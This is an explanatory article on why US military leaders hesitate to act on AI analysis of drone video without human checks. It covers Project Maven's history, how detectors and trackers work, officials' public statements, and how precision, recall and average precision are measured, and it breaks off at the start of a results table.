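# Military reluctance to rely on AI analysis of drone video: accuracy, consistency and trust

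## Drone video, the analysts who watch it and what AI is asked to do

Military analysts watch video from drones and turn it into reports that commanders can use. Since 2017 the United States, and later some of its allies, have used artificial intelligence for part of this work. Software marks the people, vehicles, buildings and weapons in the footage so that analysts need not find each one by eye. Senior officers have mostly welcomed the help, but they have often declined to act on the software's output until a person has checked it, because its accuracy is limited and changes with conditions. The best-known programme, the Pentagon's Project Maven, began in 2017 with drone video and later expanded to many kinds of intelligence and targeting.

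### Full-motion video and its watchers

Full-motion video (FMV) is continuous daylight or infrared video that a drone or other aircraft sends to people watching the ground. The camera usually sits in a steerable turret under the aircraft. The video is sent with data on the time, the aircraft's position and the direction of the lens, which software can use to work out roughly which area of ground is in the frame. The view is narrow, so an operator can watch one house in close-up for hours but must zoom out and lose detail to see the surrounding area. Infrared cameras record heat, so they work at night, but they do not show colour and lose much of the texture that helps people tell objects apart.

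Exploitation is the intelligence term for turning this video into reported findings, and the whole process is called processing, exploitation and dissemination, or PED. Richard Shultz, a professor at Tufts University, and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, describe it in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Analysts, most of them at centres in the United States, watch the screens, interpret what they see and pass their findings to units in the field. Much of this work is counting. Allen (2017), an account of Maven's first months in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes people tallying cars, individuals or activities and typing the totals into a slide or a spreadsheet. Analysts can also rewind the footage after a roadside bomb goes off to see who planted it, where that person came from and where they went.

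The volume of video quickly outgrew this workforce. By one estimate in the Modern War Institute essay, US drones sent back more than 327,000 hours of video in 2011, or 37 years of footage. Another estimate is that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, collected about 700,000 hours in 2017, or 80 years. The first figure covers all US drones and the second only one command, so they give only a rough idea of the growth.

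That volume amounts to 80 feeds running day and night. A full-time employee works perhaps 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so watching one feed continuously takes more than four people, and watching 80 takes about 350. Allen says the Pentagon had thousands of people working on drone video, but each feed needs more than one person at a time because somebody must also write, check and send the reports. By his account, a team working around the clock before AI could analyze only a fraction of a single drone's sensor data, and nobody ever looked at most of what the sensors collected, although the department was hiring analysts as fast as it could. When Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, watched video from small tactical drones in Baghdad in 2016, he asked who was analyzing it and was told that no one was.

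### From a labelled image to an alert

To work through this backlog, the Pentagon chose detectors, which are models that draw boxes around objects in an image and give each box a label and a confidence score. The details of Maven's models are secret, but all such systems follow much the same steps.

To train the AI, people first go through stored footage, draw a box around every object of interest and name it. Allen reports that Maven's team had labelled more than 150,000 images by December 2017 and hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. Training requires so many images because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, at another resolution, or in a crowd of other trucks. Obtaining the footage was also slow. According to the Modern War Institute essay, Maven's engineers posted hard drives to units overseas, asked them to copy their richest material and had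 the drives sent on to Tampa, with fifty or more in circulation at any time.

Engineers then train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, on the labelled images. The network produces boxes and labels for each image, and a training procedure measures how far these differ from the human ones and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many passes through the collection, the network can box objects in new images if they resemble the training images. It can use only the labels that people gave it, so if nobody labelled ambulances, it will label an ambulance as a van or a truck, or miss it.

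In use, the detector takes a single frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a label and a confidence score *s* between 0 and 1. It often draws several boxes around one truck, so a clean-up step measures how much each pair overlaps by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a set value, often 0.5, the software keeps the box with the higher score and drops the other.

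The software then applies a display threshold *t*, and the analyst sees a box only if *s* ≥ *t*. Suppose a frame contains ten trucks. With *t* at 0.3, the software might box nine of them along with six rocks. Its recall, the share of the objects present that it finds, is then 90 per cent, and its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 60 per cent. With *t* at 0.7, the same model might box six trucks and one rock, for a recall of 60 per cent and a precision of 86 per cent. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore choosing between missed trucks and false alarms. A score of 0.7 means a 70 per cent chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against results and found that they agree, a property that engineers call calibration.

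A box in one frame is of little use to an analyst watching 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, so a tracker links boxes over time. It uses an object's recent motion to predict where it should appear next, compares that prediction with the new boxes by position and appearance, and gives the best match the same identity number. Most trackers wait for several matching frames before they open a track, which removes many momentary errors, and keep the track open briefly if the object is hidden, as when a car passes under a tree. They also have to correct for the camera's movement. When two similar cars pass close together, the tracker can swap their numbers, and the analyst then follows the wrong car.

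Last, software uses data on the camera's position to convert a spot in the picture into a place on the map, a step known as geo-referencing, and notifies the analyst. US forces and NATO now receive these results through the Maven Smart System, software from the data-integration company Palantir that combines Maven's detections with other military data. The system shows a potential target inside a yellow box, and human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the label, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Users can select which algorithms process the data, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so two headquarters with the same software may be looking at output from different models.

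### From finding an object to judging intent

The tasks an analyst performs with video get progressively harder for software. To detect an object, a model only has to separate it from the ground around it. To classify the object, it must pick the right label, which gets harder as the labels get finer. A truck and a person differ in size and shape from any height, but a pickup with a machine gun in the back may differ from one carrying a pipe by only a handful of pixels. Maven's early algorithms had trouble telling men, women and children apart, a distinction that matters a great deal to anyone considering a strike.

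Following an object requires recognising it over time, even when trees, tunnels and traffic hide it or make it easy to confuse with something else. Recognising an activity requires a sequence of images and some idea of what usually happens in such a sequence. A man who bends down at the roadside may be changing a tyre, and only the footage from the minutes before and after can show whether he is. Intent is harder still to judge, because a farmer and a bomb-layer can make the same movements with the same shovel. People who judge intent also draw on other reports, knowledge of the place and sometimes the law. Allen points out that drone footage can inform the decision whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities and so may lawfully be attacked.

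Project Maven started with a basic task, computer vision for "object detection, classification, and alerts". Later descriptions, such as DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), add tracking. In that article, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief and a former lead of Project Maven, said the software was originally meant to "tip and cue", pointing people to what needed their attention so they didn't have to stare at a screen for 16 hours a day.

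According to the Modern War Institute essay, the special operations teams that first used the software asked for more features, including alerts about areas next to the one on the screen. They also asked whether marks on the people around a wanted man could show who was an enemy and who was a noncombatant, and whether AI could help build a "pattern of life", a record of routine comings and goings at a site. These requests call for more interpretation than finding, labelling and following objects, which is what public accounts describe the fielded video models doing. Those accounts do not describe the models judging what a person in the frame intends to do.

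### Language models and vision-language models

Attempts to automate more advanced analysis now rely on another kind of model. A large language model is a network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or word fragment, which enables it to answer questions, summarise and write code. A detector has a narrow training set and a fixed list of labels, and it returns boxes and scores. A language model returns prose on almost any subject, usually without a score that an operator could compare with a threshold.

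According to published descriptions of the Maven Smart System, its language models process the detectors' output. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections, identify patterns across time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. CSIS relays this from Manson's 2026 book on the programme and adds that, in Palantir's demonstrations, an analyst asks an assistant questions in ordinary language about detections from drone sensors. This goes some way towards analysing activity and intent, but the language models work from a list of detected objects rather than the video. If the detector has missed a truck or labelled a water tank as a missile, the language model starts from that mistake, and its fluent summary may hide how weak the original detection was.

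A vision-language model processes images and text together. One part of the network divides an image into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers, which the language part processes along with the words of a question. A user can therefore ask whether anyone is unloading the truck, even though nobody created a label for unloading. These models are larger and slower than detectors, so with drone video they commonly work from a sample of frames, often at reduced resolution, and a distant person may be barely visible. Their answers can also change with the wording of the question, and they sometimes describe things that are not there. Detectors make errors too, but testers can count them box by box.

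### Project Maven from 2017 to late 2026

Before Maven, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had already tried to automate video analysis. It started a programme called VIRAT in 2008 to let analysts search drone video for events such as a person getting into a car, and another called Mind's Eye in 2010 to have software describe actions with verbs. Both programmes attempted these advanced tasks when computers were still poor at recognising objects. In the early 2010s, neural networks became much better at recognising objects, mostly in commercial and university laboratories, while military analysts continued to examine video manually.

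In October 2016 the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence set up a small working group on automation. The group visited AI companies for two months and concluded that the department should take commercial computer vision and train it on military data. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, saw a demonstration that put dots on vehicles and asked for a proposal. In late April 2017 he signed the memo that created Maven, officially the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, with six members under Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps. They started with video from the ScanEagle, a small tactical drone, and from the larger MQ-1C Gray Eagle and MQ-9 Reaper. Allen writes that outside experts had advised the department to begin with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would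 not be a disaster. Counting cars fit that advice, so caution about relying on AI was part of the programme's design from the start.

The first algorithms reached analysts supporting missions against the Islamic State in early December 2017, about six months after the funding arrived. Allen reported that same month that users strongly praised them. Shultz and Clarke, writing later, say the naval special warfare teams who first had the tools "were not immediately impressed", though they could see the potential. They recall many false detections and an accuracy of only about 50 per cent. Their less favourable account deserves more weight because Clarke's command was the customer and favoured the project.

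Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against military work, and Palantir has been the main contractor since. By the time Palantir took over, the team had found that good algorithms were not enough, because connecting them to the military's older systems caused constant technical trouble and users needed a new interface.

Sources give conflicting dates for Maven's next moves, largely because writers use one name for both the computer-vision work and the Palantir software. In 2022 the Biden administration decided to split Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. NGA took the computer-vision models, and the AI office paid for licences for the Palantir software, called the Maven Smart System. That October, Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s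 Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that the handover was stuck. A Palantir press release says that the transfer to NGA happened in 2023 and that Maven became a "program of record" there, meaning a permanent programme with its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes both that release and a memo of 9 March 2026 from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg. The memo ordered the same status for the Maven Smart System by the end of September and moved its administration from NGA to the AI office. Both dates are therefore correct, since 2023 refers to NGA's Maven and 2026 to the order about the software.

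It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. On 24 November, Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) still referred only to the directive, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was directing the system. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the AI office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence"; its programmes continue as before. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) calls the original Project Maven "now-defunct", whereas CSIS treats Maven as a current programme whose automatic target recognition is one of the feeds into the Palantir software. Manson read the March memo to mean that, in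 theory, nothing would change for NGA's part.

The software has spread quickly. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a senior official said in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), with the war in Iran driving part of the demand. From 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the units it covers. Few of these people spend their days on drone footage. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes a system that combines object detections from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply data. Stanley has credited it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). An officer may use it every day to map supply convoys and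 never act on a detection from drone video, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much people rely on its video analysis.

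## What defence leaders have said about AI and drone video

Few senior officers reject AI outright, and most of those who urge caution also use it. Some are more reluctant than others, so they give the software different roles in analysing the same video.

In the strongest form of reluctance, analysts refuse to use the system, so they switch off the boxes it draws and watch the footage as before. In a milder form, they use the boxes to see where to look, such as at a truck, but decide for themselves what is there. Some commanders go further and let the software propose findings, such as three trucks at a crossroads, but require a person to confirm each one before anyone acts on it. In the mildest form, they accept unchecked output for some uses and not for others, perhaps to count traffic but not to identify a man for a strike.

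Officers usually describe the requirement for confirmation as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each consequential action before it happens. A reviewer can correct the software when it labels a rock as a truck, but has nothing to review when it misses a real truck. Confirmation therefore reduces false alarms, which raises precision, but it doesn't improve recall unless somebody also watches the rest of the footage.

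An officer can also hold different views on using AI for different tasks. A single speech may cover video analysis at a ground station, software that drafts battle plans, and models on board a weapon, so a quotation is hard to interpret without knowing which one the speaker meant.

### Video analysis: from refusal to supervised use

Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book on Maven in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that the programme's team deployed some of its first algorithms with special operators in Somalia, who found the software useless and disconnected it. After a contractor worked with them, the operators found that the models could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong.

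The operators had therefore moved from refusing the software to letting it direct their attention, although it was far from accurate. A tool that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can quickly dismiss its mistakes and it occasionally shows them something they missed, but they can't rely on it for findings. By 2018 Maven was used at more than 60 sites, though Kraus adds that many potential users remained reluctant.

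In August 2019 General Mike Holmes, the head of Air Combat Command, told reporters that the Air Force was still teaching the algorithms to be "as reliable as our teams of people", according to Weisgerber in *The US Military’s AI Can’t Find Targets On Its Own — Yet*. His command oversaw the Air Force's drones and the intelligence centres in the United States that process their video. Holmes said that, in general, he was not yet confident in the tools "operating without having a person following through". He compared Maven to a three-year-old with an iPad who picks out the green things while a parent checks that they are green.

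Holmes wanted a human to confirm the software's results, and he compared it with his own analysts rather than with perfection. He gave no figures for either. He expected the check to become unnecessary in time, saying "I absolutely think that's where we're going". His remarks explain why the Air Force kept people in the process in 2019, but they are now seven years old and offer little information about the models it uses today.

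Kraus describes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who became director of NGA in 2022, as "a pointed skeptic" of Maven who was fully sold on it within a few years. In a Defense Writers Group transcript (2024), Whitworth recalls that when Maven's team first briefed him as director, he "asked hard questions mainly about stewardship and return on investment", because a permanent programme needed sound principles. By this account, he was at first more concerned about management and cost than about the accuracy of the detections. However, he was responsible for the programme by the time he gave this account, and had reason to remember his doubts as questions he had since settled.

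Whitworth was praising Maven in public within months of NGA taking it over. In Defense Daily's *Maven AI/ML Platform Contributing Big Time To Operations, NGA Chief Says*, he said the technology had improved greatly and commanders were using it routinely. His most concrete claim, in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, was that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year. That figure includes satellite images and measures how much material analysts got through, not how accurate their findings were. Drone video is only part of this work, although NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists full-motion video among the agency's main efforts in computer vision.

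Whitworth attached conditions to his support. He told the Defense Writers Group on 30 August 2024 that one of the hardest tasks in targeting is distinction, the legal duty to tell combatants from non-combatants, and that a wrong identification could end in a national apology. He then announced a pilot scheme to accredit AI models for analysing imagery and other geographical data. Assessors would examine how a programme had developed and tested its model. He expected any identification made to his agency's standards of certainty to have an accredited model behind it. Accreditation can assure a commander that the developers followed a sound method, though an accredited model may still misidentify an object on an analyst's screen.

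He also said experienced people should stay involved because clever adversaries will try to corrupt the training data and confuse the models. He trusted analysts with 10 to 40 years' experience to notice this quickly and have the model corrected. These analysts were already busy, and labelling data to train the models took up more of their time. Computing power was also short, so even a commander who trusted every detection might receive some of them late. A day earlier, Whitworth had told a conference at Georgetown University that running many more detections on the computing capacity of 2017 was already slowing the system, as Breaking Defense (2024) reported.

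His position lies between the two mildest degrees. He was happy for models to scan images while analysts were asleep or looking elsewhere, but he wanted veterans to supervise the models, especially where a mistaken identity could kill someone. An NGA official named Markham has described a similar division of labour for imagery in general. Markham said in ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* that the agency wants AI to get information in minutes instead of hours to analysts, who then pass it to decision-makers. According to the same article, algorithms interpret context less well than people do.

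Other accounts suggest that people are doing less of the work. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes the analysis of full-motion video as "increasingly automated and continuous". It adds that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but does not specify that these come from drone video.

In May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, presented AI video processing as a success. In his *Statement for the Record* (Conley, 2026), he told a Senate subcommittee that a platform his command had developed was now a hub for processing full-motion video for several services. He wrote that it pairs AI with trained people and has cut the time from detection to engagement "from hours to seconds". At the hearing on 12 May, however, he said that AI had helped analysts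 spread information across the intelligence community in seconds, where normal processes could take hours, as reported by Seck (2026) in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*.

Those two claims are about different intervals. If an attack follows a detection within seconds, people have time only to glance at the evidence. If it takes seconds to send out a finding, analysts may already have studied the video for as long as they needed. The spoken version is easier to reconcile with Conley's emphasis on trained people. He did not say whether a person confirms every detection, and he gave no accuracy figure in either version.

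At the same hearing, Conley described a second tool, which is easily confused with the first but passes on existing intelligence rather than interpreting video. AI "bots" converted top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats to a lower classification and delivered it to aircrews and drone operators in two or three seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes by hand. Conley credited the tool with saving many aircraft. He said people were "on the loop" for this task, which usually means that they supervise the process without approving each item. He was therefore willing to accept less human control over warnings to friendly crews. This is reasonable, because a false warning may send a crew on a detour, which is far less serious than the death of a stranger that a false identification in video may cause.

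Conley and Whitworth did not cite inconsistent accuracy as a reason for caution. Holmes spoke of reliability, which could cover any kind of error. Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an Air Force test is more directly relevant to performance that changes with conditions.

### Lethal force and planning

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, called for a "reality check" about lethal force on 19 May 2026 at SOF Week, a special operations conference in Tampa. White and Schogol (2026) report in *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'* that the moderator had asked him about AI that finds targets for his troops, calling it a "holy grail". Bradley replied that a person who decides to use lethal violence must be confident that it will stay within the law of armed conflict. He said that there would always be a human in the loop and that his command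 tests its AI tools before deploying them.

In Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’*, Bradley said that very few systems on the battlefield, if any, use "true AI at the edge", meaning AI that runs on the drone, weapon or other device in the field rather than on servers at a headquarters. He urged care because machines cannot be held accountable and no algorithm can predict every surprise in war. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), he can nevertheless imagine AI determining which targets to hit. The two positions are compatible if software selects the targets and a person authorises each attack.

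Bradley sounded much more enthusiastic about surveillance. Three weeks before the conference, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AI and autonomy were "critical" to sensing the battlefield and to continuous surveillance of enemy forces, according to Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says*. In August he said that new tools for combining intelligence were already making joint operations faster, and pointed to the rescue of a downed F-15 pilot in April, according to Defense One (2026). Surveillance involves much more than drone video, so these comments do not show how far Bradley would rely on a detector. Given his comments, though, it would be a mistake to quote the Tampa speech as a rejection of AI analysis.

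Two Air Force programme leaders gave more specific reasons for human checks in September 2025, but they were discussing planning software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force describes an experiment in which AI produced a plan of attack in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, such as those that proposed infrared-guided weapons under cloudy skies. Claude concluded that people would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, preferred to start with narrow uses in which operators know roughly what the answer should look like and can spot a bad one.

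Cropsey's condition is easier to meet with video than with battle plans. An analyst can check a box that software has drawn around a truck by looking at the truck, whereas an officer must work through weather, fuel, weapons and enemy positions to find the flaw in a plan. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, similarly says that operators can, at least in principle, verify a model's identification of a vehicle and have engineers retrain the model if it is wrong, but that generative AI used for planning and intelligence analysis poses a different problem. Leaders' doubts about AI planning tools are therefore weak evidence that they also doubt AI that detects objects in video.

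### The case for speed

In a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, which covers more than whether it recognises objects correctly. The Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI on 9 January 2026, and Hegseth gave a speech about them three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the speech, he gave the Pentagon's AI office 30 days to define measures of how quickly its leading projects deploy AI, with reports at least monthly after that, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

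Other officials have taken the same position. According to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. When the Associated Press asked about Bradley's remarks, an unnamed Pentagon official said the aim was to build tools that help troops identify targets sooner and speed up strikes. In Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Hegseth lists "domain awareness", which means knowing who and what is in an area, among the fields where AI gives an advantage. Drone video is one source of that knowledge.

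The case for using AI on drone video is stronger than its slogans suggest, because so much of the footage goes unwatched. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor". Software that misses half the trucks in a feed nobody is watching still finds the other half, so it makes sense to compare poor analysis with no analysis at all.

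Using the software in the field also improves it, because people report its mistakes and engineers learn which objects the model confuses. A commander who waits for a reliable detector therefore deprives engineers of some of the experience they need to build one. What happened in Somalia supports this argument, because the operators there found a use for Maven only after working with a contractor on site.

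Kraus reports that two members of Maven's team defended AI by pointing to mistakes made without it. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, one blamed Google's resistance for delaying the use of AI on drone camera feeds, and wrote that the victims would otherwise have lived. The other, recalling a US friendly-fire incident, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Nobody can test the first claim, and the second is hard to reconcile with detections that were wrong more than half the time. Still, people are also harmed when humans analyse video without AI, and a commander who refuses AI has to take that into account.

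These arguments mostly support using software to direct analysts' attention. A false alarm in footage that would have gone unwatched takes an analyst a few seconds to dismiss, but acting on the same false alarm without checking it can kill people. Measuring how fast units receive AI also doesn't show how often its detections are right. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* makes this objection, arguing that the strategy judges success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance.

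In the January speech, Hegseth named test and evaluation among the areas where "barriers" now count as operational risks, and promised to remove them. He could have meant that tests are too hard to arrange or that they delay deployment. The second reading better fits the rest of the passage, which criticised people who block progress. Quicker tests would help commanders decide when to rely on a detector, but fewer tests would deprive them of the evidence that Whitworth and Bradley asked for.

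Steckler, a research scholar at GovAI writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2026, recommends that the Pentagon invest in testing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Steckler argues that trust will ultimately determine how widely forces use AI. Testing therefore matters even if the goal is speed, because a detector can reach every unit on schedule and still end up unplugged, as one did in Somalia.

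Commanders and civilian leaders disagree more about the burden of proof than about drone video itself. Bradley wants confidence in a system before it delivers violence, while Hegseth wants officials to justify delay. Helen Toner, interim head of the research centre CSET, told the Associated Press that the public often underestimates how cautiously the US military approaches new technology. She said commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire, civilian casualties and wrongly identified targets. However, Conley praised AI for its speed in terms that Hegseth could have used, so the division is not simply between military and civilian leaders.

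### How much public statements can reveal

Public statements are better evidence of policy than of performance. A general who says that people check the software's findings is describing a procedure he can order, but the test results that would show whether the software needs so much checking remain secret. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that the number of daily detections was rising steeply but would not give the figure, saying "I don't think we need to show those metrics". Maven's budget is classified, and the programme has been exempt for years from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Kraus. During the war with Iran, Bateman and Manson (2026) were still asking in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* how well AI performs on the battlefield.

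The speakers also had a stake in the subject. Whitworth was running Maven when he praised it. Conley was describing his own command's invention in a statement in which he also complained of a $1.07 billion loss in funding and looked forward to a better budget. Hegseth had made rapid deployment a goal for his whole department. Holmes's remark carries more weight because he was admitting a weakness in a project he expected to succeed, although he also commanded the analysts he used as the standard.

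The wording of leaders' remarks can be uncertain. Breaking Defense quotes Bradley urging care over AI's "integration into the delivery of the battlefield", while the Associated Press has its "inspiration into the delivery of lethality". At least one of them must have misheard him, and the last word matters because it shows what he was talking about. "Lethality" is likelier, since the rest of his answer was about violence. Nextgov calls Maven an Air Force Special Operations Command tool, although the Pentagon's intelligence office started it, so a reader could easily mistake Conley's video platform for Maven.

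All of these leaders are American, and their statements do not show how Israel uses AI analysis of drone video. NATO acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, but that does not show whether British or French officers act on its video detections without having them checked.

Failures tend to become public through journalists' reporting. The account of the disconnected software in Somalia comes from Manson's interviews. Unnamed sources told CNN that an AI-assisted intelligence report had falsely described a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme and set off US military planning (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). That error did not involve drone video. The successes officials describe and the failures journalists report are both selected cases, so they cannot establish how often a detector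 is right. That requires a count of its correct and incorrect detections under known conditions.

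## Accuracy: what the reported percentages measure

Testers score a detector by comparing the boxes it draws with the objects that people have marked by hand in the same footage. A box that matches a marked object is a true positive (TP). A box that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and a marked object with no matching box is a false negative (FN), or miss. "Accuracy" can mean several ratios of these counts, and officials and journalists seldom specify which one they mean.

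### Recall, precision and false alarms

These counts give the formulas for recall and precision:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose 100 vehicles appear in a test video. One program reports 170 vehicles, of which 80 are real. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles (its recall), but only 47 per cent of its reports are correct (its precision). A more cautious program reports only 50 vehicles, of which 40 are real, so its precision is 80 per cent but it has missed 60 vehicles. A third finds 50 of the vehicles and correctly labels 40 of those as cars or trucks, which gives 80 per cent if its makers score only the labels. A vendor could truthfully call all three "80 per cent accurate", although the first raises 90 false alarms and the other two miss at least half the vehicles.

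With video, the result also depends on whether testers count frames or objects. In an interview in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson explained that Maven's early algorithms assessed each frame separately, so the boxes they drew around objects flickered on and off. If a truck appears in 100 frames and the software boxes it in 60, recall is 60 per cent when testers count frames, but 100 per cent when they count the truck as found after a single detection.

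Precision is a poor guide to how much work false alarms create. If a drone films empty desert all night and the software raises one false alarm, precision is zero, even though that alarm creates little work. Testers therefore also measure false alarms per hour of video. At 30 frames a second, one false detection in every 10,000 frames comes to about 11 an hour, or nearly 900 across 80 feeds, unless a tracker filters them out.

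Another measure, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless things that the software wrongly reports:

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Here TN stands for true negatives, the things the AI rightly ignored. Testers can count the ordinary vehicles on a road, but they have no sensible way to count every rock, bush and shadow in a valley. The false-positive rate is therefore better suited to sorting vehicles than to searching open ground.

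### A rare target among ten thousand vehicles

Suppose software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. With a loose threshold, it finds 18 of the launchers (90 per cent recall) and wrongly flags about 200 of the other 9,980 vehicles (a 2 per cent false-positive rate), so only 18 of its about 218 alerts are correct. With a strict threshold, recall falls to 60 per cent and the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent, so it finds 12 launchers and raises about 10 false alarms.

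| Setting | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Precision | Share of all vehicles sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 18 | 2 | about 200 | about 8% | 97.98% |
| Strict threshold | 12 | 8 | about 10 | about 55% | 99.82% |
| Software that never reports a launcher | 0 | 20 | 0 | undefined | 99.80% |

The last column gives accuracy as many textbooks define it. This measure is useless here because software that never reports a launcher gets 99.80 per cent of the vehicles right and scores higher than a program that finds 18 of the 20 launchers.

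Precision is low because launchers are rare. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Only one vehicle in 500 is a launcher, so a 2 per cent false-positive rate on the other 499 produces about ten false alarms for every launcher present. For even half of the software's alerts to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.18 per cent, or one mistake in 550 ordinary vehicles.

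This also explains how a detector can pass a test and then disappoint its users. Testers often need plenty of examples of the target, so they might assemble 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles. The loose setting would find 450 of those launchers and raise 10 false alarms, a precision of 98 per cent. The same model and threshold have a precision of 8 per cent on the road. The test result is therefore of little use to a commander who does not know how common the target was in the test.

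The better threshold depends on how people use the alerts. An analyst who opens all 218 alerts from the loose setting, at half a minute each, spends less than two hours and sees 18 launchers without looking at the other 9,782 vehicles. That makes the loose setting excellent for directing attention. If officers passed the same alerts straight to a strike cell, more than nine in ten would be the wrong vehicle. The strict setting avoids about 190 false alarms but misses six more launchers, or roughly 32 false alarms avoided for each extra launcher missed. A unit hunting launchers before they fire would probably accept 32 extra checks to find one more. It still could not attack based on the strict setting's alerts alone, because almost half of them are wrong.

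### Average precision

Researchers who compare detectors usually want a score that does not depend on one threshold, so they publish average precision. To calculate it, they rank the software's detections of one kind of object from most to least confident and work down the list. Each time they reach a real object, they note the precision so far. They then add up these values and divide by the total number of real objects, including any the software never found.

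Suppose there are four trucks, and the software's ranked detections are right, right, wrong and right, so it misses the fourth truck. Precision is 1 at the first two trucks and 3/4 at the third, and the missed truck counts as zero. Average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. Many testing tools smooth the precision values slightly before averaging them. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the average precision scores for all the kinds of object, and it can hide a very poor score for one of them.

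Testers must also decide how closely a box has to fit. Under the common measure mAP50, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, where overlap is the same ratio used in a detector's clean-up step. The stricter mAP50-95 averages the results for a range of required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. Under both measures, the same error in position lowers the score more for small objects. If a box 200 pixels wide is off by five pixels in each direction, the overlap is still 0.91. For a box 20 pixels wide, the overlap falls to 0.39, which counts as both a miss and a false alarm, although an analyst would see the box on the truck and be satisfied.

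Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, show how far these measures can diverge. They started with 1,700 drone photographs containing more than 4,100 labelled objects, including soldiers, tanks, radars and rocket launchers, and made four versions of the set: greyscale, imitation thermal, imitation night vision, and one with light fog and blur. They then trained the same small commercial-style detector separately on each version. The table also gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

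| Images | Precision | Recall | F1 | mAP50 | mAP50-95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
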